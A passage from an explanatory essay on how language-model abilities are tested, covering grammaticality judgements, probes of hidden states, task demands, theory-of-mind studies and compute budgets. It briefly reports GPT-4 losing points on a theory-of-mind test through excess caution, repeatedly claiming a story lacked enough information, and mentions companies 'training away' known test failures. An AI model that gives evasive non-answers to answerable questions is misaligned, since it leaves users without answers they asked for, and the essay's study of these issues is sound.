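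Hu and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on their theory. A language model gives every string a probability above zero, including the ungrammatical "The dog are asleep". Only finitely many strings can be more probable than this one, because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. But there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, since they have no maximum length, so infinitely many of them must be less probable than "The dog are asleep". No language model could therefore pass the threshold test in general using raw probabilities, however well it had learned the grammar.

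### Tests on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B for English, and a GPT-2 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for Chinese.

If the message largely determines the probabilities of both sentences in a pair, those probabilities should be correlated across pairs, and the correlation should be weaker when the two sentences differ more in meaning. The team estimated differences in meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that are closer together for sentences with similar meanings. The results largely fitted the prediction in both languages. This is weak support for the theory, because the two sentences in a pair usually have about the same length and most of the same words, so almost any account of sentence probability would predict the correlation.

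The theory also predicts that sentence pairs with larger gaps in log probability will have larger gaps in human ratings. The team tested this using earlier studies in which people rated sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale. The gaps were correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation weakened as the paired sentences grew further apart in meaning, as the theory predicts, but the team found no clear sign of this in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs covered a narrower range of differences, that Chinese speakers' judgements may reflect slightly different factors, or that the Chinese embeddings were poor. The Chinese set also had only 213 pairs, compared with 1,883 in English, so its result is only weak evidence against the theory.

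The remaining prediction was that probability might do poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they aren't paired. Hu and colleagues measured separation by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. In the invented example, the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. They tried raw probability and four versions adjusted for length or word frequency, and none exceeded 0.75, even though the models ranked about 80% of minimal pairs correctly.

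Both figures give the chance that a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one, so they can be compared directly. Matching the sentences therefore improved on the best adjusted score by only about five percentage points. The evidence for grammatical knowledge is the accuracy on pairs. The poor separation cannot settle the dispute, because a model with no grammatical knowledge would also separate the sentences poorly.

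### What the assumptions leave open

The derivation needs six assumptions. One is that errors are about equally likely whatever the message, though Hu and colleagues say this may fail for sentences with several levels of centre embedding. Another is that an ungrammatical sentence is not close to messages much more probable than its own. "He went to the store herself" could be a slip for "He went to the store himself" or "She went to the store herself", and both are common. A model that assigns it a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" may still have learned how reflexive pronouns work.

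This creates a risk for Hu's method. When a model ranks a pair wrongly, a defender can always say that the messages were badly matched, which makes the claim that models know grammar hard to refute, as Dentella and colleagues feared. The best protection is to decide how well the messages in each pair match before looking at the model's probabilities.

The theory is also about how text comes to be written, so it applies to a model only so far as the model has learned the probabilities of real text. It doesn't imply that the model represents messages and grammaticality separately. Correct rankings show that a rule affects the model's probabilities, but they don't show how it affects them.

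Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) exploited this gap in the critics' next study, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as one about John craving a glass of cold water, and changed each ending, in this case to "cold beer" (less frequent), "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd) or "cold laptops" (odder still). They reasoned that if probability reflects grammaticality, the ungrammatical endings should raise surprisal the most. Across eight models, endings like "cold laptops" consistently raised it more than the ungrammatical ones did, and endings like "cold tears" raised it by a comparable amount.

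They compare surprisal to a diner's look of disgust. Too much salt or too much oregano can cause it, so the look alone doesn't show that the dish is too salty.

Hu's theory predicts the laptop result, since people rarely want to say that John craved a glass of laptops. The soup analogy also supports minimal pairs, because a diner who reliably grimaces at the saltier of two otherwise identical bowls can taste salt. Both sides now agree that surprisal has many causes and that a researcher cannot determine whether a sentence is grammatical from a single surprisal value. They still disagree about whether a controlled comparison is good enough and whether it is fair to people.

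### What would be a fair comparison?

Leivada and her co-authors want people and models to take the same test and meet the same standard. Hu and colleagues think a test should suit the computational architecture of the person or model taking it, because the same procedure can create extra difficulties for only one group. They borrow an example from the researcher Andrew Lampinen, who says nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube.

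The right test depends on the claim. A researcher can use any test that isolates agreement, even one that people never took, to find out whether a model has learned that "keys" takes "are". But the 2024 paper also called the models' abilities "human-like", and their near-perfect rankings cannot establish that, because people did a different task. The correlations with human acceptance are better evidence that the abilities are human-like, though they cover only how people's opinions vary across these sentences.

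A shared test also needs an agreed answer key. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) collected new human judgements on seven sentences from another study by the critics' group. People disagreed with that study's stipulated answers on six of the seven, and agreed with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on five.

Part of the critics' objection still holds. People can recognise that Noam Chomsky's example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, despite its improbable message, without comparing it to a second sentence. A string's probability doesn't separate grammaticality from how likely the message is, so any evidence that a model can make this judgment has to come from something other than string probability.

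### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for grammatical knowledge in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer before it produces probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), Wang, Qiu and colleagues, including Levy, trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from the hidden states. They took sentences from newswire and books, made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained the probe to tell the originals from the copies. On English grammar benchmarks, the probe beat string probability, including when it scored sentences one at a time. It did worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, as it should if it detects grammar rather than plausibility.

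Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. (Li is in Hu's department at Johns Hopkins.) They averaged each model's final-layer representations of grammatical sentences and of ungrammatical ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction in the model's internal space. The probe classifies a new sentence by which side of a fixed boundary it falls on along that direction. It can therefore judge a sentence without comparing it to another, as the critics had demanded.

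Li and Kim built the direction from examples in linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP, each covering a different contrast. A probe counted as successful on a set if it did significantly better than probes trained with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets with the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% with Qwen3-14B. Successful probes still misclassified many sentences. Even in the five models with the clearest signals, successful English probes were right about 67% of the time on average.

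Li and Kim then checked whether the probe was only detecting probability. They trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should have made a probe that relied on probability much less accurate. The largest average drop in accuracy for any model was 3.19 percentage points. Plausibility had a slightly larger effect than probability. The probes also partly reflected how acceptable a sentence was in general. But when Li and Kim removed the component shared with properties such as plausibility and truth, the probes worked almost as well as before, except in some of the smaller models.

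This is the best evidence so far against Katzir's claim that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. Minimal pairs are still useful. When Li and Kim used the probe to rank pairs, it did up to 13.4 points worse than string probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. Each method was better at certain contrasts, and Li and Kim recommend using both.

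Li and Kim consider it settled that models can represent grammaticality. Their results support this for the larger models, but a probe shows only that the information can be extracted from a model, not that the model uses it when choosing words. They don't know how a sentence ends up on the grammatical or ungrammatical side of the boundary, or why some contrasts remain undetectable. They also acknowledge that the training text may have included grammar lessons and linguistics papers, so some of what the probe detects could come from explicit discussions of grammaticality.

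## What does a failed or a passed test show?

In the dispute over grammar, one side took wrong answers as evidence of missing knowledge, and the other attributed them to the question. Psychologists who study children have the same disagreement. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally leaves her sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne puts it under the couch. A child who expects Sally to look on the table seems to understand that Sally has a false belief. Most children under four say she will look under the couch. They may not understand false beliefs, or they may understand them but be unable to hold back their knowledge of where the sandwich really is.

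*Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes a version by Setoh and colleagues that removes some of this difficulty. Emma puts an apple in one of two containers, and while she is away her brother takes it somewhere unknown, so children aren't drawn to point to its real location. The children also practised answering "where" questions by pointing at pictures. At two and a half, they pointed more often than chance to the container where Emma would wrongly look. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six and found that younger children were as likely to pass as older ones when they did not have to set aside their own knowledge.

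Hu and the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank applied this idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They use *task demands* to mean challenges in a test that are unrelated to the ability the researcher wants to measure.

Demands are different from difficulty. In Hermann, Hu and Mozer's *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a 2024 conference tutorial, Hu began with the sum 1 + 2. Using larger numbers and adding a division makes the arithmetic harder. Asking how many items Marco has if he has one pedometer and two pomelos keeps the arithmetic the same but adds demands on reading comprehension and vocabulary. Demands also depend on the test-taker. A pocket calculator can do the harder arithmetic but can't answer the question about Marco.

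### The demand gap

Hu and Frank expected high task demands to hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. The alternative was that a weak model would do equally badly however they tested it. They compared two pairs of methods. The first pair was *production*, in which the model writes an answer, and *forced choice*, in which the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of answers. The second was a metalinguistic prompt and direct measurement.

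| Ability | High-demand test | Low-demand test | Did the effect of the method depend on model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of set answers | Yes (z = 2.63, p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with a tempting wrong one | No significant effect |
| Word prediction | Ask which word comes next | Read the probability of the true last word | Yes (t = 7.65, p = 0.005) |
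| Grammar | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Yes (z = 2.00, p = 0.046) |

One analogy problem has the rows 593, 892, 197 and 847, 143, 542, followed by 122, 527 and a gap. The middle digit is constant within a row, and every row uses the same three first digits and the same three last digits, so the answer is 823. A reflective problem has a quick answer that is wrong. If a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the quick answer is that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50.

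Forced choice changes how the researcher uses the model's probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose a model gives the right answer, $1.50, a probability of 5% and $3 one of 4%, with the rest spread over other continuations. It passes the forced-choice test but would rarely write $1.50.

The 13 models were all base models, from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each one, Hu and Frank calculated the *demand gap*, which is the model's score on the low-demand test minus its score on the high-demand test. Where the score was an accuracy, they first converted it to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. This matters because a gap in percentage points has to shrink as both scores approach 100%. In log odds, the difference between 60% and 80% is as large as the difference between 90% and 96%.

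The gap generally shrank as models got larger. It also shrank during training, when Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at 10 points. They used only analogies (z = 2.64, p = 0.008) and word prediction (t = 24.41, p < 0.0001), because even the finished model did poorly on the high-demand versions of the other two tasks. Word prediction scores levelled off early when measured directly but kept rising when measured by prompting. Prompting alone would therefore have made the ability seem to appear later than it did.

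The evidence is uneven across the four abilities. The grammar result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. The gap on grammar was also fairly flat in two model families, Pythia and OLMo, whose prompted scores stayed close to chance at every size. Pythia's gap was flat in both reasoning tasks too. Hu and Frank speculate that this is because the Pythia models trained on about a tenth as much text as the others.

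A test with low demands can also make a weak model look more capable than it is. On the reflective problems, small models gave the right answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but they strongly favoured answers that were neither. Such a model can pass the forced-choice test without overcoming a tendency to answer $3, because it was never likely to give that answer. Larger models strongly favoured the tempting answer and did no better overall.

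### When is a demand "auxiliary"?

Hu and Frank call their notion of a task demand informal. They judged demands low when a test resembled the model's training or narrowed the possible answers. But narrowing the answers does not always help. They cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing between them, and suggest that the wrong options were deliberately hard to reject. The notion also risks circularity, because a defender of the model could attribute any failure to some task demand.

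Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, offer a stricter criterion. A feature of a test is a genuine demand if it lowers performance, and it is auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. They agree with Hu and Frank that reporting a grammatical judgment meets both conditions. (In Hu's later work with Song and Mahowald, the largest models did better on grammar when prompted, so for them the prompt would fail the first condition.)

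The second condition can be hard to apply. One group of researchers found that language models solved letter analogies about as well as people. In these analogies, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Another group shuffled the alphabet, found that scores fell, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf treat the counting as auxiliary, but a critic could answer that a general ability should include following an unfamiliar order. An evaluator can test the counting separately. If a model cannot find the letter two places along in the shuffled alphabet, its failure on the analogy shows little about whether it can reason by analogy.

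### Passing for the wrong reason

*Theory of mind* is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel. In one well-known study, GPT-4 solved 75% of the false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Other researchers found that small changes to such tasks made models fail. Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind mostly because they mean different things by "having" it.

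One definition of theory of mind, *behaviour matching*, requires a model to draw the same conclusions as people about what someone believes. The other, *computation matching*, requires it to reach those conclusions in the way people do. The successes mostly support the claim that models match people's behaviour, and the failures mostly count against the claim that they match people's computations, so the two sets of results are compatible.

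Hu, Sosa and Ullman prefer the second definition. They imagine an engineer who hears about the mirror test, which an animal or child passes by touching its own forehead after seeing a red dot there in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. They also imagine a multiplication program that looks up answers in a table. It adds an entry each time it gets an answer wrong, so its scores keep improving even though its method stays the same.

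They worry that something similar happens to commercial models, because companies may train them on the questions that exposed a failure. They call this "training away" and recommend testing openly available models that stay fixed. New questions would help only briefly, because the company may receive them as soon as someone runs the test.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) includes a test on which both passes and failures were misleading. In one of the test's stories, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer is no, as it is for every story of this kind.

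GPT-4 scored below people because it was too cautious. Its usual mistake was to reply that the story didn't give enough information, and only two of 349 answers from the GPT models stated that the character did know. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. Llama 2 70B scored above people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it was generally biased towards answering that characters didn't know things. Because the correct answer to the original question was always no, that bias was enough to earn full marks, and Llama probably passed without working out what the character knew.

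### The transparent bag

In the standard version of another test, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label and wrongly believes that the bag contains chocolate. Tomer Ullman, one of Hu's co-authors, had earlier changed the story to make the bag transparent. Sam should then believe that it contains popcorn, but models that had passed the original test still answered "chocolate". This looks like strong evidence that they had learned only the pattern of the usual story.

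Researchers had assumed that people would cope with such changes. Strachan and colleagues tried several on 757 people, who failed on half of them. Models still did significantly worse than people, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman acknowledge, but the human errors show that the altered items test more than theory of mind. A model might fail because it cannot update Sam's belief, because it doesn't connect transparency with seeing, or because the story has become more complicated.

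Putting the scene into words adds another problem, because readers tend to assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. A child watching puppets can see that the bag is transparent and ignore the label. But a written story that says Sam cannot smell or taste the contents may suggest that the label is her only evidence. Hu, Sosa and Ullman suspect that training models to be cooperative could make them give such details too much weight.

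### Does the method have to be human?

Millière and Rathkopf think it is a mistake, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", to treat any difference from the human method as proof that a model lacks an ability. Their example, like one of Hu's, is arithmetic. A model might learn a general procedure for addition that differs from the one people use, and Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to deny that such a model can add.

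This is consistent with what Hu and her co-authors say about the lookup table, which fails on any pair of numbers it doesn't contain. Both groups would reject the table, but they would disagree about a model whose method is general but differs from the one people use. By the computation-matching definition, that model lacks theory of mind as people have it, while Millière and Rathkopf would count it as competent.

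Millière and Rathkopf have the better standard for a capability test. Someone who wants to know whether a model will keep track of what its users believe needs to know whether its method works in new situations, and it doesn't have to be a human method to do that. Computation matching also requires knowing how people infer beliefs. Psychologists disagree about whether people use a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or infer beliefs more directly from visible cues, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman don't try to settle this. Their definition makes more sense for research that uses models to learn about people, which is much of Hu's own work, though they expect it to help in building AI systems too.

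The difference may be smaller in practice than in the definitions. One benchmark that Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend trains a model on scenes in which a character crosses a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then tests it on scenes with a hole in a barrier. The same principle, that people take the easier route, applies to both. The benchmark therefore tests for a general method, whether or not humans use it.

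Detailed patterns of error can also provide evidence about the method. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models a memory test in which they had to say whether each letter matched the one two places earlier. Like people, the models were more likely to report a match wrongly when the letter had appeared at a nearby position. But they also reported matches for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who checked only for the human-like effect would have missed this difference.

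Hu's encyclopedia article *AI Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the need for human-like strategies as a topic of debate and doesn't take a side, so it is more cautious on this point than the 2025 paper.

### Designing a better test

The advice in these papers starts with the construct. "Theory of mind" is too broad to test with one story about a bag. A narrower construct would be the ability to work out what Sam believes from what Sam can see, and the evaluator should also state whether the claim is about behaviour or computation. Hu, Sosa and Ullman then recommend listing the task demands, adding control conditions and measuring how people actually do. For the transparent bag, an evaluator could use controls like these:

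| Control | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ask whether someone can see what is inside a transparent bag | The model doesn't connect transparency with seeing, so the original failure says little about beliefs |
| Keep the bag transparent but remove the label | The misleading label is not the main problem |
| Keep the bag opaque and add an irrelevant sentence | Extra detail alone is enough to disrupt the answer |
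| Give people the same stories | The item is hard for people too, so a model's error on it doesn't set the model apart |

If the model passes the first three controls and still answers "chocolate" for the labelled, transparent bag, the case against it is much stronger. The evaluator should also compare methods, for example by asking for a written answer and, where available, comparing the probabilities of "popcorn" and "chocolate" as the next word. If the results differ, reporting only one of them would hide the disagreement.

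The right level of task demands depends on the test's purpose. Hu and Frank distinguish tests designed to be adversarial from tests designed to reveal knowledge. A scientist who wants to know whether a model has an ability should remove as many other obstacles as possible. A company about to release a product that could cause emotional or physical harm may need the strictest adversarial test, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman say, because its users will not remove the obstacles. If a support chatbot misjudges what a distressed person believes, the effect on that person is the same whether the cause was a weak theory of mind or a confusingly worded message.

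Testing for dangerous abilities is different, and these papers don't discuss it. Underestimating a model can be the more harmful error here, because a determined user may find a better way to draw out the ability than the test did. The evaluator therefore needs to look for what the model can do under favourable conditions, even if it usually fails.

### Tests that stop too early

A model can also fail because it runs out of computation. Millière and Rathkopf treat this separately from task demands, because a shortage of computation limits the main task instead of adding another one. They tested a model that can repeat its internal processing before answering. The test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and after more rounds it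 favoured "glow sticks".

In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect on a much larger scale, independently of Hu's argument about task demands. Its *More compute, more capability* reports tests of AI agents with different limits on the number of tokens (word pieces) they could process. About 8% of the tasks in one set of cybersecurity tests were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the length of tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

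Hu and Frank's high-demand tests understated the abilities of smaller models most, while small token budgets understated those of the newest models most, because those models gained more from extra computation. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a stronger model needs less help to show what it can do.

More computation did not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of health-related tasks, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But a plateau doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit, because a timeout or a cap on the number of turns can also produce one, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.
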